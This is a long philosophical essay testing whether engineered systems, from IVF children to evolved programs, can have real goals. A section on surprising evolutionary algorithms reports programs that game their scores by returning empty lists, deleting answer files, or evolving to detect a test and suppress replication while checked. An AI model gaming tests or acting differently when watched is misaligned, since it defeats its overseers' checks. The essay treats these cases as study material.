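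This preference isn't irrational. Someone may treasure a grandmother's wedding ring and feel nothing for a perfect replica. But people who would pay less for a copy of a painting don't usually deny that the copy is a painting, and someone who prefers a mined diamond can likewise admit that a lab-grown one is a diamond. The experiments show that origin affects what people think a thing is worth, but not that it affects what kind of thing it is.

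### Champagne, Picassos and dire wolves

Lab-grown diamonds are a counterexample to the claim that nothing people make can be the real thing. They don't show that people can make a real example of every kind of thing, because some kinds are defined partly by their origin.

taylor.town's *Synthetic Intelligence*, a blog post, gives the example of champagne. In the European Union, a sparkling wine is champagne only if it comes from the Champagne region of France. Two bottles might taste exactly alike and have the same chemical composition, but if the grapes for one of them grew near Paris, it isn't champagne. Dennett made a similar comparison in 1978. A chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour, a famous Bordeaux, would still be a fake, but any vodka is real vodka, whoever made it. Pictures differ in the same way. A copy of a Picasso isn't a Picasso even if every molecule is in the right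 place, whereas any printer can produce a real Coca-Cola logo (though perhaps not a legal one).

These examples show that origin can matter, but they give no reason to think that natural origins are the ones that matter. People make both champagne and Picassos, and a copy of either is not the real thing because it came from the wrong people or the wrong place, not because people made it. So a defender of premise 1 can't support it just by saying that a real goal is like a bottle of champagne.

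The post on taylor.town answers the comparison with art differently. An artwork is authentic if the right author made it, but on a secular view human minds have no author, so a machine's mind can't be a forgery of anyone's work. This works against the comparison with a Picasso, but not against every kind that depends on origin. Wolves have no author either, yet many biologists would say an animal is a wolf because of its ancestors.

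A dispute about wolves shows how complicated this can be. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had recovered DNA from an ancient tooth and an even older skull, and compared it with grey wolf DNA. They made 20 changes to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, cloned embryos from the cells, and implanted the embryos in dogs. Three pale pups survived, and the company named them Romulus, Remus and Khaleesi.

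Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended the announcement by saying that people devise species categories and that it is reasonable to classify an animal by how it looks. Canid experts at the International Union for Conservation of Nature replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor substitutes for them. Shapiro later described the pups as grey wolves with 20 edits.

Critics often said that the pups had the wrong ancestors, but the pups also have the wrong genetic make-up. Colossal estimates that grey wolves and dire wolves share about 99.5% of their DNA. In a genome of roughly 2.4 billion letters, that leaves about 12 million differences, and the scientists made 20 changes. Biologists who classify animals by descent and those who classify them by genes should therefore both call the pups grey wolves. Only someone who classifies by appearance could call them dire wolves, and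 by that standard a piece of glass that looked enough like a diamond might count as one.

We would need an animal with a complete dire wolf genome, assembled by scientists letter by letter, to separate descent from make-up. Someone who defines species by make-up would call it a dire wolf. It is less clear what someone who defines species by descent should say. The animal's mother might be a dog, but its genes would still be copies of genes that real dire wolves carried, even though they were copied through a computer after a gap of thousands of years. On a theory like Millikan's, in which functions pass from earlier items to their copies, the animal's organs might even inherit the functions of the original dire wolves' organs.

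We can tell whether Romulus wants food without settling whether he is a grey wolf or a dire wolf. His ancestors went through natural selection either way, so he isn't a counterexample to premise 1. But his case shows that an animal's species can depend on its past in a way that has no bearing on what it is trying to do.

### What would correspond to the carbon?

We can tell that a lab-grown diamond is real because we know what makes something a diamond. To apply the comparison to machines, we would need to know what makes something a goal, or at least a case of intelligence. People who use the comparison give quite different answers to that question.

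Law thinks a structure like the brain's is what matters. She agrees with much of what Searle says about computer programs that only manipulate symbols, and thinks an artificial neural network has a better claim to be synthetic intelligence the more closely it resembles real neurons. It would also need senses and some way to act, because the words of an isolated network don't refer to anything.

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, also calls a synthetic diamond a real one, but thinks the computation is what matters. On this view, a machine that runs the right algorithms for thinking really thinks, whatever it is made of. Poole and Mackworth judge intelligence by behaviour alone. They say there can be fake tsunamis, but suggest in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that there can't be fake intelligence, because anything that acts intelligently is intelligent.

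A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way home might have a goal by the third standard but not by the first. The comparison with diamonds doesn't settle which standard is right, since each writer has simply assumed that something other than origin matters the way carbon does in a diamond. Searle, who pointed out that a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down, could accept the comparison too, with an artificial brain as the lab-grown diamond and a computer program as the piece of glass.

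Rapaport has a good reply to that example. A computer that composes music in the style of Bach isn't simulating composition, because it produces a new piece of music. So whether a computer does something or only simulates it depends on the activity. Finding a charging dock seems more like composing than burning, since the robot really reaches the dock. But this doesn't show that the robot has a goal, because Nagel's marble also really reaches the bottom of its bowl.

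A defender of premise 1 can object, more seriously, that a diamond has no standard to meet. A cloudy or cracked diamond may disappoint a jeweller, but the crystal itself hasn't failed at anything. A goal does set a standard, and Millikan explains such standards by their history. Diamonds give her nothing to explain, so they can't show that her explanation is unnecessary. Papineau could add that the members of some kinds belong together because they share a cause, not because they share a make-up.

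The comparison is still useful, but only against people whose sole objection to a machine's goals is that someone made the machine.

In their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that people sometimes classify an artefact by what it does and sometimes by its origin. They think the choice is a matter of convention, and that no convention has yet been established for artificial minds. For example, English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. Their view is plausible for swimming, because everyone already knows what a submarine does and nothing else depends on the verb. It is less plausible for goals, because people attribute goals partly to predict what a thing will do next.

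Donald Davidson's reaction to another imaginary case suggests that people don't treat thinking as they treat champagne. In a passage from 1990 that Rapaport quotes, Davidson says that discovering his best friend had hatched from an egg would probably not change his opinion that the friend could think. This is consistent with his verdict on Swampman, because a friend who had hatched from an egg would still have spent years dealing with the world.

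## What do children conceived by IVF show?

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), technicians mix eggs and sperm in a laboratory dish, watch the embryos grow for a few days and choose which to transfer to a womb. IVF and related treatments have led to more than 13 million births, according to *Epigenetic, environmental, and sex-specific programming of long-term health* (Rhon-Calderon, Hemphill and Bartolomei, 2026).

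The journalist Phineas Rueckert (2026) was conceived by IVF after Rueckert's parents had tried for seven years to have a child. Only one of their seven embryos reached implantation. Rueckert's brother was conceived without treatment and born two and a half years later. If both siblings want the last slice of cake, nobody would think that IVF makes Rueckert's desire for it any less real.

Clinics now intervene more than they did then. Software from the company AIVF scores each embryo from 1 to 10. Another company, Conceivable, has used AI models to select promising sperm and embryos and robotic tools to fertilise the eggs, and the about 20 babies born this way presumably want milk as much as other babies do.

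Children conceived by IVF are a counterexample to a simple version of the origin argument, that a thing can't have real goals if people deliberately intervened in making it. The post on taylor.town begins its defence of synthetic intelligence with test-tube babies. They are a better example than diamonds because a child can fail at something, for instance by reaching for a biscuit and missing, while a diamond has no standard to meet.

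But the example doesn't refute premise 1. The child's genome wasn't designed at the clinic but came from two parents whose ancestors went through natural selection. So if functions depend on past selection, the child's heart has the function of pumping for the same reason anyone else's does. IVF is also more like growing a diamond in a press than growing one from gas, because once sperm and egg have met, the embryo develops much as it would have in its mother's body. A defender of premise 1 can therefore say that the child has goals because it came about by the usual process, even though part of that process happened in an unusual place.

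IVF is also a weak test of premise 2, because an embryologist picks the embryo most likely to lead to a birth and doesn't decide what the child will want.

### What conception in a laboratory changes

Being conceived by IVF is a historical property, like being lab-grown. It could still have effects that doctors can measure, and researchers have looked for them in very large groups of children.

*Congenital anomalies observed in children conceived through assisted reproductive technology* (Bhat, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) combined 70 studies of about 770,000 children born after assisted reproduction and 41 million others. About 3.45% of the first group had a birth defect, compared with 2.48% of the others, so the risk was roughly 39% higher. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a slightly lower risk to nearly double the risk.

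*Frozen embryo transfer linked to twice the childhood cancer rate* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a Danish study that followed 1.1 million children for a median of 20 years. Each year, about 41 per 100,000 children from frozen embryos developed cancer, compared with 18 per 100,000 children whose parents had no fertility treatment. The researchers found no increase among children conceived by conventional IVF. The number of cancers was small, and other large studies have had mixed results.

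Freezing embryos is also associated with higher birthweight. Kondowe, Gittins and colleagues (2026), in *Birthweight trends for babies born using Assisted Reproductive Treatments*, studied 140,859 single babies born in the UK after treatment. Those from frozen embryos weighed about 80 grams more than those from fresh ones, after allowing for the length of the pregnancy and other factors. For comparison, boys weighed 135 grams more than girls.

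Couples who need IVF differ from couples who don't, so higher risks among children born after IVF don't by themselves show that the treatment is responsible. *Perinatal health in a cohort of children conceived after assisted reproduction* found that single babies born after treatment were 30% more likely than other babies to be admitted to hospital with a problem that began around birth. But when the researchers compared these children with their own naturally conceived siblings, the difference disappeared (risk ratio 0.97, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 1.12). At least part of the higher risk therefore seems to come from the family rather than the treatment.

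School grades illustrate the same problem. Goisis and Kravdal (2026), in *Assisted Reproductive Technologies and Offspring's School Grades by Maternal Education*, studied 929,017 Norwegians, including 9,100 whose parents had used assisted reproduction. Among children whose mothers had no higher education, those born after treatment had grades at 16 that were 0.17 standard deviations higher than their peers'. But their parents were also older and richer, and more often lived together. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, these children's grades were 0.18 standard deviations lower than their peers'. For children of more educated mothers, the grades were 0.06 standard deviations higher before adjustment and 0.08 lower after it. All of these gaps are small compared with the half a standard deviation by which girls outperformed boys.

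Animal experiments avoid the problem of different parents. *Modest increase in the de novo single nucleotide mutation rate* (2025) compared 12 mice born after IVF with 16 conceived naturally, all from one inbred strain and raised in the same controlled conditions. The IVF mice had about 30% more new single-letter changes in their DNA. This is good evidence that the procedure itself can alter an animal, though the researchers warn against applying the result directly to people.

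Studies of human DNA give less clear results. *Are children born after medical assisted reproduction at greater risk*, a small study, found that the father's age affected the number of new mutations but the method of conception didn't. *Babies Conceived Through IVF May Carry a Hidden Signature in Their DNA* (Öz, 2026) describes a later study of 8,328 babies that linked particular steps in treatment to new changes in DNA. Öz also reports that 33 children conceived by IVF had slightly more of a self-copying stretch of DNA called LINE-1 than 42 other children. If larger studies confirm this, LINE-1 might become a weak clue to how a person was conceived, much as a lack of nitrogen can suggest that a diamond was grown in a lab.

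So the causal reading of the claim about origins probably holds for IVF to some extent. But none of these effects, including heart defects and the slightly higher birth weight of babies from frozen embryos, changes what kind of being results.

There is also no sign that IVF affects a child's ability to want things. *Successful assisted reproduction treatment and its psychological outcomes for parents and children* pooled results from two families of intelligence test and found no difference on either. *Subfecundity, Infertility Treatment, and Child Neurodevelopment* (Kahn, Hipwell and colleagues, 2026) compared 268 American children born after IVF with 6,794 whose parents had conceived easily, and found no clear difference in behavioural problems. Even if a method of conception damaged a child's brain so badly that the child could want nothing, the child would lack goals because of the state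 of its brain, whatever had caused the damage.

### Begotten or made

Some people object to IVF because they think it turns children into products. A classic source for this view is *Begotten or Made?* (O'Donovan, 2022), a reissue of lectures that the theologian Oliver O'Donovan wrote for a London series in 1983 and published in 1984.

The title comes from the Nicene Creed, which calls the Son of God "begotten, not made" because he shares the Father's being. O'Donovan finds a similar contrast in human life. We beget beings like ourselves, and we determine what they are only by being human ourselves. Something we make, whether a table or a symphony, is the product of our decisions. It is at our disposal and can never be our equal, because "man's will is the law of its being".

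This sounds much like the origin argument, and it would have an alarming implication if a child conceived in a dish counted as made. But O'Donovan distinguishes between using technique to assist procreation and turning procreation into a technical operation, so IVF need not count as making a child. One sympathetic review, Ethics and Culture's *Begotten or Made?*, even finds him too open to the possibility that IVF is legitimate. His harshest remarks concern producing embryos for research, which he says, in a passage quoted by Mere Orthodoxy, demonstrates that "when we start making human beings we necessarily stop loving them".

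That is hard to believe of parents, since people who go through repeated treatment usually love the child they get. It is more plausible of institutions. *The Dark Shadow of Eugenics*, in First Things, repeats the line in criticising clinics that test embryos and, in effect, let only those that pass live.

Michael Hanby goes further than O'Donovan in a 2014 article for Humanum Review. He starts from Aristotle's contrast between living things and artefacts, and argues that IVF treats the embryo as if it were an artefact and so does violence to what the child is, however loving the parents may be. But if the embryo were an artefact, treating it as one would be accurate. Hanby's complaint makes sense only if the child has ends of its own despite how it came to exist, which is the opposite of what the origin argument implies.

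People often confuse judgments about IVF with judgments about the children conceived by it. In First Things' *The Tragedy of IVF* (2024), a critic of the procedure describes giving several lectures against it and being asked after each one whether children born by IVF are human beings. The person asking was usually the parent or grandparent of such a child.

Most critics of IVF readily accept that children conceived by it are fully human. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor calls IVF a "human industrial revolution" but regards every embryo as fully human from fertilisation. When the writer Michael Shermer accused him of contradicting himself, Egnor replied in Mind Matters' *Michael Shermer Disagrees With Me on the Ethics of IVF* that one can welcome a child conceived by rape and condemn the rape without contradiction. The US Catholic bishops take the same position in *Children as Commodities*,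 which says that children deserve to be "begotten, not made" and that they are persons with full human dignity.

It isn't obvious that a way of conceiving a child can wrong it if the child would not otherwise have existed, but a 2013 post on the blog What's Wrong with the World argues that it can. According to the post, technicians who deliberately conceived a severely disabled child would wrong that child, even though it could not have existed without their manipulation. The post argues that IVF also wrongs a child, by making it possible for others to freeze, reject or sell it. A defender of IVF can reply that the disabled child has to live with the disability, whereas most children born by IVF have no comparable burden. Whoever is right, the post's argument depends on the child being somebody who can be wronged, so it can't support the idea that the child lacks something other children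 have.

### Choosing a child's traits

The Gospel Coalition's *Begotten or Made?* points out that O'Donovan thought randomness was one of the main things that separate begetting from technique. Parents can now pay to reduce that randomness slightly. Rueckert reports that Heliospect Genomics charged $50,000 to rank up to 100 embryos by predicted IQ and other traits. Parents who use such a ranking are still choosing among genomes that chance produced, but genetic engineering could add a trait they had specified.

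In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that this could damage a person's sense of being free. His argument goes roughly as follows:

- To live as a free and equal member of society, a person has to be able to see herself as the author of her own life.
- To do that, she has to regard her natural starting point as something that no other person had at their disposal. She must see herself as "grown" and not "made".
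- If someone else chose her genes in order to realise a plan, she may be unable to see herself that way.
- So she may not regard her life as fully her own, or herself as the equal of the person who designed her.

A daughter who resents the piano lessons her parents planned for her can argue with them and quit, but she can't give up genes that someone chose for her. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, Habermas objects that the designer denies her the right to endorse or repudiate the project. Levy, in *The Future of Human Nature*, a review of Habermas's book, notes that Habermas would still permit interventions to prevent very serious congenital defects.

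Herissone-Kelly collects several replies to Habermas in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*. One is that genes don't fix a life story, since someone with genes for athletic talent may prefer to play chess. John Harris points out that parents and teachers already influence children enormously, so if such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous. Michael Sandel, who also opposes enhancement, adds that children don't choose their own genes in ordinary conception either, so a designer doesn't take that decision away from them. Elizabeth Fenton attacks Habermas's underlying distinction between the natural and the artificial, and Blackford thinks she demolishes it.

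These replies are strong against the claim that design makes a person unfree, but Habermas is mainly concerned with how she sees herself, and that concern has a different weakness. Suppose a clinic mixes up two files, so that a woman with designed genes believes hers came about by chance, while a second woman wrongly believes her parents chose hers. The second woman will be the one who wonders whether her ambitions are really her own, so the trouble comes from what she believes about her origin rather than from the origin itself. Habermas could answer that the designer has still put himself in an unequal relationship with the first woman, even if she never finds out. That may be true, but it is a reason to think he has wronged her rather than a reason to think she has fewer goals.

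Herissone-Kelly still thinks Habermas's worry has some merit, and tentatively proposes that people are fully responsible for an action only if it comes from abilities that no human being has wholly chosen. He imagines having his genes altered so that he could train to run a four-minute mile. He feels that somebody would have run the mile, but that in an important sense it wouldn't have been him, much as if he had strapped motors to his legs.

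Sandel expects the opposite effect. He thinks people who control their own genes will be responsible for more, so a coach may one day blame a basketball player for being too short. It is hard to know whether he or Herissone-Kelly is right. But even in Herissone-Kelly's example, the runner wanted to run a four-minute mile and went to great lengths to do it, so he has no reason to doubt that the goal was his, even if he may doubt that the achievement is.

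### The zygote argument

Habermas worried about parents who choose some of a child's genes, while the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a designer who settles everything a child will ever do.

Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at any time fix everything that happens afterwards. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows everything about the universe and its laws, and uses this knowledge to work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would lead to that event. She assembles the zygote atom by atom inside a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, a rational man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks over a decision, judges that a certain action would be best and performs it, causing the event Diana wanted.

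Mele doesn't say what the action is. Suppose that Ernie sells his house to pay for his sister's operation, and that Diana wanted the house to be empty that winter. As *Zygote Argument Remixed* sets it out, Mele's argument has three steps:

1. Because of the way his zygote came to exist, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
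3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele himself doesn't accept the conclusion, but the argument is one reason he won't endorse the opposite view, that people could be free in a deterministic universe.

Step 1 appeals to people because Ernie seems to be carrying out Diana's plan. She settled what he would do before he was born, and her plan could not fail. Some philosophers accept step 1 but reject step 2. They say Diana's intention distinguishes Ernie's case from ordinary conception, since ordinary parents don't conceive a child in order to empty a particular house thirty years later.

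The exact-duplicate test makes this reply look weak. Imagine that an ordinary couple in a similar universe happen to conceive a zygote identical to the one Ernie grew from, in identical surroundings. Their son grows up just as Ernie did and sells his house after the same sleepless night, for the same reasons. It would be odd to praise him but not Ernie for generosity, merely because a stranger once hoped Ernie would do it.

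Other philosophers reject step 1. On their view, responsibility depends on the capacities a person has when he acts. Ernie understood what he was giving up, weighed it against his sister's health and had the self-control to act on his conclusion. John Martin Fischer takes a similar position. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he thinks a person can be responsible if the design was confined to the start of his life, but not if someone manipulates him directly when he acts. Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, likewise argues that having no control over one's zygote undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions. Not everyone shares the intuition behind the argument, either. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, concludes that ordinary people's reactions to such cases don't support the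 argument.

Even if Ernie isn't responsible and ordinary people are no different from him, the argument also doesn't show that determinism is the reason. Perhaps nobody is responsible in any universe, because nobody creates himself. *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015) reports that Mele, after hearing its author's criticisms, removed from his conclusion the claim that determinism is what takes freedom away.

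We can know whether Ernie has goals without settling this dispute. In Mele's story, Ernie deliberates and acts on his own judgement, and the question of whether he is responsible arises only because he does. Foxes and toddlers have goals without being morally responsible for what they do. Responsibility may also depend on the past in ways that goals don't. Swampman might want to get out of the swamp, but he wouldn't be to blame for a promise Davidson had broken the day before the lightning struck.

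Ernie's goal isn't really Diana's either, since he wants his sister to recover and Diana wants an empty house. In the same way, a sheepdog's urge to herd doesn't belong to its breeders.

Ernie is a harder case for premise 1 than any child from a fertility clinic, because he may not have inherited his genome from anyone. If Diana copied human genes, he may still count as the product of a selected lineage. But if she worked out the whole pattern from physics, and it resembles a human genome only by chance, then like Swampman he has no ancestors. A defender of premise 1 must either count thirty years of learning as a kind of selection or accept that Ernie had no real goal when he sold his house.

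## Do programs evolved in a computer have real goals?

Ernie had a designer but perhaps no ancestors, while some computer programs have both. Engineers set up the process that produces these programs, but each one descends from a long line of earlier programs, and the engineers often can't say how it works. The origin argument depends on the assumption that nothing can be both selected and engineered, so these programs test it directly.

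### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Suppose engineers want a program that makes a legged robot walk but don't know how to write one. They can use an evolutionary algorithm instead. They choose a rule for scoring candidates (programmers call it a fitness function), such as how far the robot gets before it falls. The computer then does roughly this:

1. It generates a population of candidates, perhaps 100 lists of random numbers that control the robot's legs.
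2. It tries each candidate in a simulator and records the score.
3. It discards the candidates with the worst scores.
4. It copies the others to refill the population, changing a few numbers in each copy at random.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new population.

Early on, nearly every robot collapses immediately. One may happen to topple forwards and score slightly better than the rest, so the next population contains many copies of it, and one of those may take half a step before it topples. The improvements add up over many rounds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, where breeders mate the fastest horses in the hope of faster foals.

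### The ST5 antenna

In the early 2000s NASA was preparing three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. Each was about half a metre across and needed one antenna on top and another underneath. A contractor had already designed an antenna by conventional methods. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how they evolved an alternative.

Each candidate was a short list of commands for making an antenna out of wire, such as "add a piece of this length" or "turn by this angle". The computer followed the commands, simulated the result and multiplied three numbers to get a score, with lower scores being better. The first number measured how far the signal fell short of its target strength in different directions. The second was the number of directions in which the signal was below the acceptable minimum. The third measured how badly the antenna matched the satellite's electronics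 at the two radio frequencies it had to use. According to SpaceNews, the software started with random designs and took about 10 hours.

The engineers were already testing an evolved antenna for flight when the mission moved to a lower orbit. That antenna had four identical arms and couldn't send a signal straight up, which the new orbit required. The engineers set the software to search for a single arm without branches, rewrote the scoring rule, and had a new prototype within a month. The new antenna became the first computer-evolved hardware in space on 22 March 2006. In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas had an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's.

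The bends in this antenna plausibly have selected-effects functions. Each bend is there because earlier designs with a similar bend scored better than others, and no engineer intended that specific bend. But the antenna doesn't pursue anything. If it worked loose and pointed the wrong way, it would not turn itself back. Like a stag's antlers, it has a function but no goal, so a test of premise 1 needs evolved programs that act.

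### High scores that nobody wanted

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms had surprised them. In many of the stories, a candidate got an excellent score without doing what the researcher intended.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. Sims hoped they would develop legs or a snake-like wriggle, but they became tall, rigid towers that picked up speed quickly by falling over. Another researcher, Krcah, wanted creatures that could jump, and scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some evolved into a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air and raised their scores almost tenfold.

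Programs for repairing other programs gave similar results. In one case, the computer had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. The winning candidate always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, the score depended on how closely the output matched files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates got perfect scores.

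These cases are a problem for premise 2, which says that engineers put the goals into an engineered system. Krcah wanted to evolve jumping, but selection favoured raising a particular block. If the pole has a function at all, it is to raise that block, whatever Krcah wanted.

Few of them are convincing examples of goals, though. A tower that falls over isn't trying to go fast, any more than Nagel's marble is trying to reach the bottom of its bowl. The sorting program returns an empty list whatever numbers it receives.

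A better example is a set of small robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. Each had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strength of the connections between them. The usual way to wire such a robot makes it steer smoothly towards the light. Some of the evolved robots backed towards the light instead, and others spun in circles that drifted towards it. Spinning worked at higher speeds than the usual method, coped better with differences between robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

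If someone moved the lamp, a robot like this would presumably change course. It reaches the same result from different starting points, and selection favoured its ancestors for reaching it. Those were the two conditions that seemed to explain a fox's goals.

### A dilemma for the origin argument

Does the robot have the goal of reaching the light?

- If it does, some engineered systems have real goals, and the argument's conclusion is false.
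- If it doesn't, a fox must have something that the robot lacks, and that something isn't a history of selection. Whatever it is, it was doing the work in the original argument.

Premise 1 makes selection necessary for real goals but not sufficient, so the robot could meet that requirement and still have no goals. But then premise 1 doesn't help to exclude the robot, and a defender needs another premise to do that. If the new premise concerns what the robot is like now, the argument for excluding it no longer depends on its origin.

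The defender can also say that the robot went through the wrong kind of selection, because a programmer chose the score, nothing lived or died, and the candidates didn't reproduce themselves. Two comparisons help test these objections. One is with animal breeding, since nobody doubts that horses and dogs have goals, and the other is with programs that copy themselves.

### Programs that copy themselves

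Avida is software in which small programs, known as avidians, compete for space and processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started with a program that could copy itself, one instruction at a time, but do nothing else useful. Copying errors made some offspring differ from their parents. Programs that performed certain logical operations on the numbers they received got extra processing time, which let them copy themselves faster.

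The hardest of these operations, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they match. This ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, it appeared 111 mutational steps after the ancestor, in a program of 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the ability. The mutation just before EQU appeared had been very harmful by itself, but the program lost EQU when the researchers reversed that mutation.

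The philosopher Robert Pennock argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that systems of evolving programs simulate organic evolution in one sense but are instances of evolution in another. This seems right. A simulated fire is only a simulation, but Avidians contain real copies of their parents' instructions, and some programs really do leave more copies than others.

#### "The programmer chose the score"

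The fact that people chose what a program was selected for doesn't show that the program has no goals of its own. Jason Lohn, who worked on the evolved ST5 antenna, said, "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have". Dog breeders also choose what to select for, and a sheepdog still has its own urge to herd.

Boudry and Friederich think that the difference between breeding and natural selection matters. They accept a standard minimal definition, on which natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. But they add that a process that meets this definition is less Darwinian the more foresight directs it. They argue from this that AI systems need not become selfish, since people can select for docility, as they have with farm animals. This is a reasonable argument about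 which traits selection will produce, but it doesn't show that directed selection produces no goals, or less real ones. Docile cows still want grass, and a dog's hunger is as real as a wolf's even though people bred dogs.

Researchers using Avida have less control than a breeder does. They decide which operations to reward, but *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* stresses that they don't set how fast any program replicates, which depends on how the program's instructions work in its environment.

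Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop avidians from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and selection had favoured avidians that stopped copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, some avidians evolved to perform the useful operations only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test and copying themselves faster afterwards.

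#### "Nothing lives or dies"

In SpaceRef's *‘Borg’ Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*, Lohn compares the design process to Darwin's "survival of the fittest", with the strongest designs surviving. This is a figure of speech, since the designs are computer files and nothing dies when one is deleted.

But breeding doesn't require death either. A slow racehorse may live for twenty years in a field, but if it has no foals, the breeder has still selected against it. Avida does have something like death, though. A new avidian takes over a place next to its parent, "effectively killing the previous resident", as *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* puts it.

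An objection from Jaeger and the organisational account is that losing a place in memory isn't really dying, because an avidian doesn't have to do anything to hold itself together. This objection concerns what a thing is now, whatever its past.

#### "The variants don't reproduce themselves"

In most evolutionary algorithms, the computer does the copying. A horse breeder chooses which horses mate, but the mare produces the foal. So this objection, unlike the others, distinguishes horses from the light-seeking robots.

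Requiring that a system copy itself to have real goals doesn't exclude avidians, which do copy themselves. It is also hard to see why it should matter who does the copying. Suppose farmers bred turkeys too heavy to mate, and produced every later generation by choosing which birds to clone. After a hundred generations, the turkeys would still want grain, even though the farmers had done all the copying.

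The three objections therefore apply to avidians about as little as they could to anything in a computer, but avidians still aren't very good candidates for having goals. Most of them run the same loop of instructions until something replaces them. Ofria's responded to their inputs, but only by copying or not copying, rather like the plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. The robots' history is less natural, but they behave much more like animals. Avidians don't seem more likely than the robots to have goals, though they should if the kind of selection is what matters most.

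### One set point, three histories

A defender might now accept that evolved programs can have goals but deny that other programs can. An invented example tests this position. A heating controller stores one number, its set point, and switches on the boiler whenever the room is colder than that. Three controllers, A, B and C, start with a set point of 10 degrees and end with a set point of 20.

**A: setting by hand.** An installer types in 20.

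**B: selection.** A computer tests several set points, scores each by its error, (x − 20)², and makes variants of the best one. It first tests 8, 10, 12 and 14 and keeps 14, with an error of 36. It then tests 12, 14, 16 and 17 and keeps 17, with an error of 9. Finally, it tests 15, 17, 19 and 20 and keeps 20, with an error of 0.

**C: gradient descent.** The computer calculates the slope of the error, which is 2(x − 20), and moves the set point against the slope with a step size of 0.1:

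new x = x − 0.1 × 2(x − 20)

At 10 the slope is −20, so the set point rises by 2, to 12. There the slope is −16, so it rises by 1.6, to 13.6. The next value is 14.88. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 20, so the set point never quite reaches it. But after 24 steps it is just over 19.95, which a controller that stores one decimal place records as 20.0.

The three stored programs are now identical. If someone opens a window, all three controllers run their boilers for longer. Can their goals differ?

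If premise 1 is true, only B could have a real goal. This is consistent, since a genuine banknote and a perfect counterfeit also differ only in their origin. But the premise has odd results. If the installer loses the labels, nobody will ever be able to find out which house's heating has a goal. And suppose a householder reads "20" on B's display and types it into a new controller. Premise 1 seems to require deciding whether the householder has copied B, in which case the new controller might inherit B's history, or has set a controller by hand.

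If a heating controller seems too simple to have goals, the example works just as well with the whole control program of a light-seeking robot. Suppose an engineer happened to write exactly the program that evolved and loaded it into an identical robot. Both robots would spin towards the lamp along the same kind of path. Such duplicates are easy to make with short programs, whereas Swampman requires an absurd coincidence.

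### When evolution amounts to gradient descent

B and C reached 20 by different routes. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021) that the two routes can be the same on average for neural networks.

One very simple form of evolution works on a single network. The computer adds a small random number to each of the network's adjustable weights, keeps the change only if the error doesn't go up, and repeats the process. If the changes are small enough, the weights change as they would under a form of gradient descent with some random noise added.

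In the heating controller, for example, the computer rejects the half of all small random changes that move the set point away from 20 and keeps the other half. If the changes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average movement per attempt is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With σ at 0.1 degrees, the set point rises by about 0.04 degrees per attempt and takes about 250 attempts to get from 10 to 20. A network with many weights also moves sideways, but it is equally likely to move in either direction, so over many runs the sideways movements cancel out and only the downhill movement remains.

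Under this strict rule, the average speed is the same on steep and gentle slopes, whereas C slowed down as it approached 20. Whitelam and colleagues also studied a more lenient rule, which accepts a change that would raise the error by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes the rule stricter. Under the lenient rule, the average movement is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In a test of the strict rule on a network with 7,489 adjustable numbers, averaging 100 evolutionary runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent.

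The result has several limits:

- It is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. With larger mutations a network may still learn, but in a different way.
- The error must depend only on the weights (and not, for example, on luck during the test).
- It holds for each run only with noise, and individual runs can wander a long way from the average.
- It doesn't cover more complicated methods in which networks in a population influence one another or mutations change how a network is wired.

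So it doesn't apply to the ST5 antenna, whose list of commands could change its structure, and it doesn't show that natural selection is gradient descent.

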